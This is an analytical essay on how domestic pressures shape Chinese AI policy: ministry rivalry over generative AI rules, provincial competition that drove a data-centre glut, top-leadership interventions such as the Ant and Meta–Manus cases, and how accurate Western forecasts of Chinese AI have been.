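Allison's point about routine explains the strict draft better than rivalry does. Carnegie concludes that regulators began with their established approach, which emphasised control. Angela Zhang traces the CAC's content requirements through more than 30 earlier regulations. The CAC took the April draft's security assessment from a 2018 rule on services that could influence public opinion. Its officials apparently treated chatbots much as they had treated news feeds. There is no evidence that they asked for more than they expected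 to get as a negotiating tactic, though they might have.

Some of the softening might have happened even without rival ministries or orders from above. Engineers and lawyers explained that nobody could guarantee that everything a chatbot said was true. A sensible regulator with no rivals might have dropped the requirement after hearing this.

The evidence therefore suggests that rivalry between ministries played a limited role. The leadership's concern for growth made a milder text likely but did not determine which clauses would change. The scholars' amendment to the security assessment shows that people below the top leadership could influence the details. It is not known whether the NDRC persuaded the CAC to make any particular change.

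The most useful fact for a forecaster in April 2023 was that the CAC alone had issued the draft. Anyone who read it as Beijing's settled position would have expected very strict rules. Sun and Zeng, writing after the comment period closed, expected the CAC to revise it and other agencies to influence the regulation of generative AI. But a forecaster who assumed that revision meant looser rules would have been wrong in 2021, when the algorithm rules became stricter after the draft. If several agencies still have to sign a draft, there is good reason to expect changes, but predicting their direction also requires knowing what the leadership currently wants.

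## How does competition between provinces shape AI industrial policy?

Local governments control much of the public money for AI, so bureaucratic competition between them affects how much China builds and where. It has less effect on what chatbots are allowed to say.

In the usual account, Beijing sets a broad goal and provincial leaders publicly declare their support, a ritual known as *biaotai*. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* describes officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong calling special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions on AI. Each province then writes its own plan and puts up money, sometimes because central funding depends on it. In American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), Gregory and Hammond give the example of the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which started with 60 billion yuan. Provinces usually have to commit their own capital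 to get national capital of this kind.

Officials also change posts every few years, as Li Lecheng's career shows. A provincial leader can take credit for opening a data centre and leave before anyone knows whether it has customers. Roughly, he has a personal reason to build it when:

credit for opening it > chance that it stands idle × blame he would receive

A provincial leader who expects to be running another province by the time a new data centre's results are clear has little to lose if it sits empty, so he will build it even when that is the likely result. Leaders of other provinces face the same choice, so one central plan can produce dozens of similar local plans.

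### Do officials compete for promotion?

This account assumes that good results win promotions. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) found that between 1979 and 1995, top provincial leaders with better economic results were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

Later research has weakened this finding. *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (Wiebe, 2021) found no evidence that growth earned promotion for politicians in prefectures, the level of government below the provinces. *The Limits of Meritocracy* compares two measures of how well mayors enforced the one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported results predicted promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The study's explanation is that the government meant to reward performance but underestimated how hard it was to verify.

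AI projects seem vulnerable to the same problem. A city can announce its computing capacity as soon as the machines are installed, but higher-level officials would struggle to check how much useful work the machines do.

*Does performance competition impact China's leadership behaviour* tests whether competition for promotion changes what officials do. Using city budgets and borrowing from 2000 to 2015, it finds no significant effect from either the number of posts available or an official's own advantage in the contest. This counts against the usual account that such competition drives officials' behaviour. But the study measured how much cities spent and borrowed, not what they bought, so it would not detect a mayor moving money from a business park to a data centre.

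Provinces could crowd into AI even if their officials were not seeking promotion. Officials also want tax revenue and jobs, and copying a neighbour's policy is safer than inventing one. The motive matters for a forecast because an official who wants revenue will probably stop building when projects lose money, while one who wants credit from Beijing may continue until Beijing objects.

### Local plans, funds and vouchers

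Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, points out that 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council published its national plan in 2017. Many provinces published AI policies soon after the national plan. All 14 of the earlier provinces issued more, and Zeng thinks some were relabelling old projects to get central support. The provinces evidently did not need Beijing to interest them in AI, though the national plan may have made them more ambitious.

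The provinces' targets added up to far more than the national one. The State Council wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces set targets totalling 344 billion, and Shanghai's and Sichuan's targets alone would have met the national goal. One widely cited estimate put the industry's actual size in 2019 at 57 billion. Officials and companies could also stretch the definition of AI. Zeng cites a Deloitte report that at least 90 per cent of China's supposed AI companies were fake and used the label to obtain subsidies.

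China gained an average of 238 new government venture funds a year from 2013 to 2018. Smaller cities have them too. According to Zhang Lulu and Xu Wuxin (2026), Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, has invested just over half of its 2 billion yuan fund, mainly in electricity and computing infrastructure.

Many cities have also issued computing vouchers, which the NDRC encouraged in December 2023. The vouchers pay part of a company's bill for renting AI chips, typically 30 to 60 per cent, Gregory and Hammond report. Most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 50 million yuan a year for computing vouchers and another 20 million for AI model vouchers, according to Lian Peng (2026).

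A company with a computing bill of 1 million yuan would pay 700,000 in a city whose vouchers cover 30 per cent and 400,000 in one whose vouchers cover 60. If the company would have rented the same chips anyway, the more generous city has spent an extra 300,000 yuan to move business from one part of China to another. If the lower price lets the company train a model it could not otherwise afford, the voucher has created new demand. There are no national figures on how often each happens.

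Some local computing vouchers serve national aims. Beijing's city government reimburses 40 per cent of the cost of Chinese-made computing but only 30 per cent for foreign computing. Other vouchers work against the central government's efforts to send computing work to poorer western regions. The most generous offers come from rich cities such as Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

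### "AI Plus" in 31 provinces

In August 2025 the State Council addressed *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* to every provincial government. The initiative is usually called "AI Plus", and the provinces' new five-year plans suggest how they responded to it. In *超1400次高频提及 地方"十五五"规划点题人工智能*, He Jueyuan and Guo Bohao counted more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 plans, an average of about 45 each.

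People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) presents the provinces' AI plans as evidence of specialisation. Anhui, which makes electric vehicles, wants an AI model for cars. Henan wants AI for its tourist sites, and Ningxia plans datasets on its wine industry. But 23 provinces want to expand or improve computing infrastructure, 27 plan high-quality datasets and 17 are working on models and algorithms. Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, urged the provinces to avoid "disorderly competition and blind expansion", which suggests that the NDRC still considered both a danger.

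Provinces also promote AI in similar ways. Zhao Chengcheng (2025) analysed 84 local AI policy documents and found that regions used a fairly narrow set of tools, mostly ones that increase supply. Provinces may therefore aim to specialise in different products while offering companies much the same help.

### The data-centre boom

Data centres are the clearest case of local governments overdoing a central policy. In 2022 the NDRC launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a scheme to use data centres in the west, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. The scheme included eight planned hubs containing ten clusters. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* then called for more AI computing and set national targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Beijing had asked for expansion, so the provinces are not solely to blame for the excess.

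By February 2024, Guizhou, Shandong, Anhui, Tianjin and Sichuan were all promising better or larger computing facilities, according to China Electronics News (2024). Guizhou alone aimed for 200,000 AI chips. Provinces outside the hub scheme also built data centres. The Strategist reports that Shaanxi built 22 large ones in the hope of becoming a hub later.

MIIT had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres of all kinds by June 2025, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). EMARKETER's *From boom to bust* reports that more than 500 centres specifically for AI were launched in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating. Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators were behind these AI projects. Reuters also reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

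Many of the data centres were underused. Four people told Reuters that centres were using 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) relays Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of new computing resources were unused, which is roughly consistent with the Reuters figure. The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) had already cited a government-affiliated report that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their processing power, but that figure was for ordinary processors, not AI chips.

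A project manager told Reuters that investors and local governments had built data centres without checking demand because they expected the state to be the customer. Location made this worse, because many centres in western China had missed the national target of a maximum 20-millisecond delay and were too slow for services that need an instant response. Centres also bought different chips from Nvidia and Huawei, which made it hard to combine their spare capacity. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* adds that DeepSeek's cheap model reduced demand, because many companies adapted it instead of training their own.

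### How Beijing responded

The central government tried to limit the building of new data centres and find customers for existing ones. Early in 2025 the NDRC began a national review. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted new projects to show they had a buyer for their computing power. The Strategist reports a rule barring new large centres in cities where existing ones ran at less than half capacity.

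In May 2025, MIIT published a plan to connect computing centres across the country so that customers could use them regardless of who owned them (Gong, 2025, *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*). The ministry also worked with the three state telecoms companies on a way to sell spare capacity, and hoped to standardise the connections by 2028.

At a meeting on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that the provinces' new projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025) quotes him as asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* put the remarks on its front page. According to The Strategist, Xi also warned against officials who invest recklessly and leave before the debts appear, behaviour that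 short postings encourage.

Some local governments had already become more cautious. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in the 18 months before its July 2025 report, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Most of those 18 months came before the NDRC's review, so poor returns probably made some local governments cautious before Beijing intervened.

Building continued, however. A year after Xi's remarks, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning projects from major cities. Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, had plans for a 100 billion yuan computing park. Jiashan county, near Shanghai, had opened the first phase of a centre that can perform 15 billion billion operations a second (15 exaflops).

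These projects do not necessarily defy Beijing. Both are near large cities with plenty of potential customers, and the NDRC's ban covered local governments' role in small projects, not large ones. Beijing has also become more ambitious. Global Times' *China's top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) cites a June 2026 Bloomberg report that China was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years.

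### A glut and a shortage

China's AI computing capacity reached 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). Xinhua reported that it had reached 2,185 exaflops by June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier. These official figures measure installed capacity, whether or not customers use it.

Demand for the best chips has grown even faster. Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that AI agents and large language models have caused a shortage of advanced computing, while weaker machines sit underused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference in November 2026 that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector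 Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* also quotes a Tencent manager as saying that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent rents out computing, however, so it benefits if customers expect a shortage.

Zheng listed three causes: customers need different types of chips from those available, machines stand idle outside peak hours, and places with cheap electricity lack customers. Provincial competition clearly contributed to the third. It may have contributed to the first, if officials bought whatever chips they could get, but American export controls also limited the choice. The second would exist even if one national company owned all the machines.

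### Effective design or duplication?

Gregory and Hammond see provincial competition as part of an effective national system in which Beijing sets the direction, provinces compete to attract AI companies, and successful local policies spread. The provinces use similar tools but end up with different roles, with Hangzhou developing models, Shenzhen making robots and Guizhou housing data centres. Arenal, Armuña and colleagues also conclude in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (2025) that competition between specialised regions for talent and capital has helped Chinese AI advance.

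Zeng argues that local governments pursue their own economic interests, with little thought for geopolitics, rather than taking part in a coordinated national effort. He thinks foreign analysts vastly exaggerate Beijing's ability to direct them. When every province repeats the central slogan, it creates an illusion of unity. On this view, the analysts have made the error Jervis called the perception of centralisation.

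Analysts disagree about whether Guizhou's data centres are a success. The province is poor and mountainous, with cheap hydroelectric power and a mild climate. Gregory and Hammond call Guizhou a success for specialisation. They expect it to have 190 exaflops of computing power in 2026, and report that demand at its main cluster rose by more than 500 per cent in the year to early 2025. The Strategist argues that Guizhou has not made a profit from its data centres despite huge subsidies, and has high debts and corruption in the industry. Both accounts could be accurate, because a province can attract customers by charging less than the service costs to provide.

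Gregory and Hammond also concede to their opponents that most local officials crowd around the same priorities, and that the provinces with useful special roles got them through geography and existing industries rather than instructions from Beijing. If so, much of the specialisation would be evidence of local advantage rather than national design, although the NDRC did choose where to put the computing hubs.

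None of these writers made dated forecasts, but their arguments imply different results.

| | If competition is part of an effective design | If competition mainly causes duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Local money adds to central money and goes where each province has an advantage | Local plans exceed demand, and building continues after Beijing warns against it |
| Waste | Temporary, because demand catches up or Beijing corrects the excess | Lasting, because no one can easily use or combine the idle machines |
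| Speed | Fast construction and fast adoption | Fast construction, but slow progress towards a working national network |

Up to 2025, the evidence on spending favoured the duplication argument. Local targets for 2020 were more than twice the national one, and centres were built without customers. Private demand has since changed the pattern of spending. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together made $20 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026. Reuters found roughly $3.5 billion of state procurement for the whole of 2024. The two figures cover different things, but they suggest that provincial budgets now account for less of the total than either side implies.

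The evidence on waste is mixed. Sixth Tone compares China's empty data centres to the unused fibre-optic cables of the 1990s, which later carried traffic for Google and Netflix. The growth in demand since 2025 partly supports the comparison, and Everlyn and colleagues say that companies have filled new AI data centres remarkably quickly. But they also report high vacancy rates, and the idle machines are often the weaker ones. Companies may find another use for a building and its power supply, but an outdated chip loses value much faster than a cable does.

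China routinely finishes a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months, according to Everlyn and colleagues, who credit ample electricity and labour, prefabricated parts and a lack of public protest. Eager local officials probably help with permits and land, but China might have built almost as fast without competition between them. Connecting the centres has taken longer. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that China had about 70 routes linking computing hubs to major regions, and had approved 17 regional nodes for a national network. Two months later, Zheng was still describing places that had cheap power but no customers.

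Zeng was more convincing about Beijing's limited control than about China's prospects. In 2020 he argued that foreigners exaggerated China's progress in AI, and that the boom would not make the country more competitive unless companies found real demand. Everlyn and colleagues now place China "at the frontier of the global model race". Poor coordination wasted money, but it did not keep Chinese companies from building excellent models. Zeng did identify the reason, crediting private companies rather than government plans with most of the industry's success.

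In 2022, a forecaster who treated China as a unitary actor could have predicted a large expansion of computing capacity from the central plans alone. To predict that much of it would sit unused three years later, the forecaster also had to know that local officials could gain from opening a data centre whether or not anyone used it. Those local incentives would have been a poor guide to 2026, when advanced chips were scarce and the largest buyers were private companies.

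## When does the top leadership override these pressures?

Xi's complaint about AI projects in July 2025 did not stop towns from planning data centres. Yet other orders from the top have closed most of an industry and cancelled a completed sale. People who defend outsiders for focusing mainly on the top leadership rely on cases like the last two, in which companies, local governments and sometimes ministries lost.

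### The case for watching the top

Xi can remove almost anyone who might resist him. The legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader with allies filling the Politburo Standing Committee. According to Trivium China's *Beijing pulls a new lever* (2026), an anti-corruption campaign has purged roughly 90 per cent of China's senior generals since 2023, and two former defence ministers received suspended death sentences in May 2026. Senior generals would be among the people best placed to join the kind of collective action against a leader that Weeks describes.

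The party's central commissions outrank the ministries, so Xi can use them to settle disputes that would otherwise end in bargaining. Xi leads the National Security Commission, and senior party leaders usually read its reports directly.

The top leadership can also influence decisions it doesn't make itself. An official whose promotion depends on pleasing Xi will try to guess what Xi wants, and so will his rivals in other ministries. They may compete fiercely, but only over who best serves the same aim. In that case, a forecaster who ignored the competition would lose very little accuracy.

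Two policies show how much financial strain on local governments the leadership will accept. In 2020 it limited borrowing by property developers, although local governments depended on selling them land. It also kept the Zero COVID lockdowns until December 2022, although local governments paid for much of the testing and quarantine. The Carnegie Endowment describes debt crises so severe that many local governments could not pay salaries.

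But Zero COVID ended within weeks of street protests against it. By then the virus was spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

### The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Ma also controlled Ant Group, which was days away from the largest stock-market listing in history. The securities regulator had already approved the listing. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended it, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had made the decision himself.

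The central bank and the banking regulator had their own reasons to want the listing suspended, since Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while leaving banks with nearly all of the risk. Both agencies gained from the suspension and decided much of how Ant had to reorganise afterwards. But they had worried about Ant for years without stopping it, so Xi's intervention, rather than their concerns, explains why a listing that was acceptable in October was impossible in November.

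In December 2020 the Politburo called for an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital". Two weeks later the market regulator opened an investigation into Alibaba, and in April 2021 it fined the company $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. Merchants had long complained that Alibaba forced them to sell only on its sites, so the regulator had a genuine case, but it apparently waited for political permission to bring it.

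Bureaucratic competition explains more of what happened to Didi, a ride-hailing company that listed in New York on 30 June 2021. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for a consultancy, says in Trivium China's *Beijing Unwinds the Meta-Manus Deal* that regulators had specifically told Didi not to list. Two days after the listing, the CAC announced a cybersecurity investigation. New rules then gave the CAC the power to review foreign listings by platforms with data on more than a million users. The agency had thus punished a company that ignored it and gained power in the process. The leadership must at least have tolerated this, but Xi's role is less well documented than in Ant's case.

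In July 2021 the offices of the Central Committee and the State Council banned companies from teaching school subjects for profit. Xi had commented on the education ministry's earlier plans. Parents had complained about the cost of tutoring and the pressure on children, and leaders feared that the expense was discouraging couples from having babies. These complaints help explain why officials chose this industry, but limits on fees or hours would have addressed most of them. Many parents kept paying for illegal tutoring after the ban.

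Companies and their employees bore most of the losses. Ant had expected to list at a value of more than $300 billion, but its 2023 share buyback valued it at about $79 billion. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, laid off 60,000 people.

No single agency could have run a campaign that covered finance, competition, data and education, which suggests that the leadership chose the direction. The agencies had more say over how severe the campaign was. Andrew Polk, Schaefer's colleague, repeats a description of Chinese regulators as "good at direction, bad at magnitude". Regulators also gained the power to impose larger fines. Before the crackdown, Schaefer says, a company that failed to declare a merger paid 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). The revised law allows fines of several per cent of a company's annual revenue.

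### Four periods, two causes

The Carnegie Endowment explains the crackdown as one stage in a cycle. It divides AI policy since 2017 into four periods and attributes the changes between them to the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology and the state of the economy. The leadership tightens control when both are strong and loosens it when both are weak.

| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
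|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Low, since China saw itself as catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | High, with Chinese companies leading in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Strict rules and large fines |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, with high youth unemployment | Milder rules |
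| "Crossroads", since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek | Weak | Not yet clear |

Carnegie argues that China's economy and its confidence in its technology moved together until 2025, which made policy fairly predictable. But in the first period Carnegie describes, the economy was growing steadily while China thought its technology was behind, and the government regulated lightly. Confidence matches policy in all three completed periods, while the economy matches policy in only two. If confidence were all that mattered, Beijing would be expected to have tightened control after DeepSeek's success, regardless of the economy.

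The economy probably does matter, though. In March 2022, when China was struggling with lockdowns and falling share prices, Vice Premier Liu He promised that regulators would soon finish their campaign against the technology platforms. A loss of technological confidence could not have been the reason, because ChatGPT was not released until eight months later.

Three completed periods are too few to separate the two causes, and other explanations are possible. The government had few AI rules in 2017 partly because the technology was new. The crackdown began in a year of very low growth, so the economic explanation works only if leaders already expected the recovery of 2021. Carnegie also has no independent measure of the leaders' confidence. It infers this from Chinese companies' achievements and partly from the strictness of the policies it is trying to explain.

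Both causes affect policy through the leadership's judgement, so Carnegie's explanation would hold even if ministries never disagreed. The explanation therefore supports the view that outsiders should focus mainly on the top leaders, although Carnegie also describes a good deal of rivalry among officials below them.

### Did control tighten in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025, when Beijing's confidence was high but the economy was weak, Carnegie made no firm prediction about AI controls. It saw early signs that Beijing was tightening them and thought it would go further if the economy improved.

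Control tightened in several areas. The government made labels on AI-generated content compulsory, the CAC punished more companies, and new rules closed much of the market for companion chatbots. The authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. But the government kept pressing companies and local governments to use AI, and it still had not passed a national AI law. In February 2025 Xi even invited Jack Ma to his meeting with entrepreneurs.

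It is hard to say whether the economy had improved enough to explain the tightening, because one month of mixed figures does not establish a recovery. In April 2026 the official manufacturing survey index was 50.3, barely above the 50 mark that separates growth from contraction. Trivium China reported that sales of existing homes in 20 large cities were 17 per cent higher than a year earlier.

The leadership seems to have tightened some kinds of control and not others, whereas in Carnegie's account control rises or falls as a whole. Stopping a company from moving abroad hurts the domestic economy less, at least at first, than stopping hospitals and factories from using AI. A government with a weak economy and good technology might well block the move but let hospitals and factories keep using AI.

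Even restrictions on foreign owners have an economic cost. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, so they needed foreign money. Yet according to Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that Beijing was considering requiring leading AI companies to get approval before accepting American investment.

Economic weakness can also be a reason to regulate. On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued guidelines on AI and jobs. Their 18 tasks include creating a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI and strengthening protection for people in flexible work, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Fear of unemployment encouraged milder AI rules in 2023, but by 2026 AI was itself a possible cause of unemployment, so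 the same fear could lead to stricter rules.

### The review of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as managing files and writing software with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022.

- Mid-2025: Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Regulators reviewed the move and let it pass because they thought Manus had no core technology that others could not copy, according to AI Directory, which summarises a Financial Times report.
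- December 2025: Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.
- Soon afterwards: the National Security Commission called the deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base, as OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal* relays.
- January 2026: the commerce ministry said it would examine the deal with other agencies.
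- March 2026: the NDRC summoned the two founders, and the authorities barred them from leaving China.
- 27 April 2026: the NDRC prohibited the purchase in a one-sentence notice and told the parties to undo it.
- August 2026: Manus went back to operating independently, by the account in CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

If the commission did judge the deal first, the leadership reached its view before the ministries had properly begun their review. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one Financial Times report based on two people who learned of the outcome later. Many websites repeat the story but add no new evidence.

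The NDRC's notice offers some indirect support, because it suggests that officials chose the outcome before the legal argument and so were probably acting on instructions. It did not name the laws it relied on, whereas the notice about Didi had named two. Schaefer takes this as a sign that regulators were still working out their legal case, because the rules on foreign investment cover companies in China and Meta had bought one in Singapore. The trade lawyer Cui Fan suggested a way the rules could still apply. He thought that a Cayman Islands company owned both the Singapore business and, through Hong Kong, the original developer in China, so if Meta bought the Cayman company, control of the Chinese one would change too. Schaefer stresses that this is speculation.

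There are also some signs that officials disagreed about the decision. OODA Loop reports that some worried about sending a discouraging signal to the technology sector. In its first public response, the commerce ministry expressed support for Chinese companies' cross-border business before saying that they must obey the law (Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*).

Many lawyers had expected the government to use export controls, but it used an investment review run from an office in the NDRC, which had apparently never announced a prohibition before. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the NDRC and the commerce ministry lead the review jointly, so the choice does not necessarily mean that the NDRC had won a contest between them. The investment rules also give officials a clear power to reverse a completed purchase, which is enough to explain why the government would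 choose them.

The worried officials did not prevent the ban, and no public evidence shows that they softened it. The NDRC imposed no fine, but the investment rules don't provide for one.

There is also no sign that audience costs or popular nationalism forced the decision. Beijing had made no public threat about Manus, and the reports mention no outcry. Foreign policy is a better explanation. A person briefed on the decision said it was meant to deter similar sales and build leverage before the Trump–Xi summit in May, according to The Irish Times' *China blocks Meta's $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026).

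A fairly simple understanding of Beijing's aims was enough to predict the ban. Trivium says it warned in January that the government would intervene. Someone who relied on the regulators' earlier decision about the move to Singapore would have expected the sale to go ahead.

### The October 2026 guidance

On 9 October 2026 the Central Committee and the State Council published 19 measures to develop "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. AI is only one part of the document. Beijing Review's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026) reports that the measures call for full implementation of AI Plus and wider use of AI across industries. They also call for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, to keep it safe, reliable and controllable.

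The main measure of success is a large rise in total factor productivity, according to Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*. This is the part of economic growth that extra machines, buildings and workers do not explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose a province builds data centres that increase its capital by 10 per cent, while its workforce stays the same and its output grows by 3 per cent. If capital earns 40 per cent of income, productivity growth is 3 − (0.4 × 10), or −1 per cent. An idle data centre lowers this figure because it adds capital without adding output.

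If the party really promoted officials on this basis, they would have much less incentive to build without customers. But provincial officials could report flattering productivity figures, much as mayors could report flattering results under the one-child policy.

The document offers something to almost every agency, promising to balance government with the market, self-reliance with openness, and development with security. That could reflect bargaining, but party documents are often written this way, and no account of the drafting has appeared. The plan for AI monitoring came a month after Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had asked for something similar. Little of the plan can be attributed to him, though, because Carnegie had found officials discussing the same kind of system in 2025, and Xi had used the words "safe, reliable and controllable" in 2018. There is therefore no clear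 sign of bargaining here.

### The draft export controls

A week later, on 16 October, the commerce ministry and MOST proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information networks.

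The draft leaves Chinese companies plenty of room to sell abroad. It covers restricted models deployed overseas, but not models that foreign customers use over the internet while they run on a company's own servers. It also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or research papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

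These exceptions may reflect bargaining. In July, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export limits on advanced models and had talked with large technology companies about restricting foreign access. At the Shanghai conference that month, leaders of Chinese AI labs said they felt no pressure to stop publishing their models. Graylin and colleagues offered three explanations: the labs had not been told, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrow.

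The October draft was fairly narrow. Foreign customers had become the main source of growth for Chinese AI companies, so both the companies and the growth agencies had good reason to ask for the exceptions. But a leadership that wanted to guard military technology and still sell AI abroad would have written much the same text without any pressure from them. No report identifies an agency or company that won a particular change.

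Little can be inferred from the two signatures, because the commerce ministry and MOST have issued this list together for many years. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. That explanation is hard to accept entirely after the Manus affair and the new outbound investment rules that took effect in July. The sequence suggests that the top leadership reacted to one alarming sale and ministries then wrote general rules to stop others like it.

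The export control list was still a draft that the ministries could change. Fortune's headline, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), described the restrictions as in force, which may have led some readers to think the matter was settled. A separate requirement for exporters to register in advance did take effect that day, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026).

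### What the top decides itself

| Kind of decision | Who seems to decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| National aims for AI | Top leadership | The 2017 plan and the October 2026 guidance |
| Stopping a company that seems to defy the state or leave its control | Top leadership, at least in the largest cases | Strong for Ant, one press report for Manus, uncertain for Didi |
| Ending an industry for social reasons | Top leadership | Xi's comments on the tutoring plans |
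| Legal method and size of penalties | Ministries | The Alibaba and Didi investigations and the Manus notice |
| Detailed duties in AI rules | Ministries, with advice from scholars and companies | The 2023 generative AI rules |
| Where to build data centres | Provinces and cities, within NDRC limits | Construction that continued after Xi's complaint |

The table probably overstates how often the top leadership intervenes in disputes over companies, because journalists look for Xi's role in dramatic cases such as Ant and Manus but rarely investigate who approved an ordinary sale. The table may understate his influence on AI rules, since a private instruction to the CAC would leave no trace in the published text. The Nvidia restrictions are missing because there is no reliable account of who decided them.

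In both the Ant and Manus cases, the government reversed something a regulator had allowed, within two weeks for Ant and less than a year for Manus. Rival ministries usually produce delays and compromises, so a sudden reversal with no new facts about the company is a reasonable sign that someone above the ministries has stepped in.

Xi can stop a single company more easily than he can restrain local governments. Cancelling Ant's listing took one order to one stock exchange, and undoing the Manus sale meant pressuring two founders whom the authorities could keep in China. To prevent wasteful data centres, he needs thousands of local officials to turn down projects that would help their careers, and he cannot check each one himself.

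## Do Western forecasts leave domestic pressures out, and does that make them less accurate?

Leaving domestic pressures out of a forecast matters only if it makes the forecast less accurate. Twelve forecasts and claims about Chinese AI since 2022 give a rough idea of whether it does. They come from people who feared China, people who dismissed it, and specialists who follow its ministries. Six are about what Chinese companies would be able to build, and the other six are about what the Chinese government would want or do.

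Audience costs, popular nationalism and bureaucratic competition act on officials, so they should matter more for predicting policy than for predicting the quality of a company's next model. They affect model quality only indirectly, for example by changing which chips the company may buy.

The twelve forecasts are a poor sample because critics collected several of them for looking wrong, and some are offhand remarks that the forecasters might have worded differently in a report.

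### What Chinese companies could build

When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, many people expected Chinese AI to falter. Some predicted "annihilation", according to the World Economic Forum (2025).

Around 2023, the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy said on a podcast that non-Western countries posed no appreciable risk. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects this and similar statements. It also describes a common argument that the Chinese Communist Party's attachment to censorship and stability would hold China back. Leahy replied that only American companies were driving the AI race when he spoke, which would make his remark a description of that time rather than a prediction.

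Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took China more seriously. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he judged Chinese language models to be at best equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. But he expected China to catch up by building more power plants and data centres than the United States, and by stealing algorithms. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that, unless security improved, American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. AGI usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual tasks.

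*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of the next few years in which the leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind the best American models in mid-2026.

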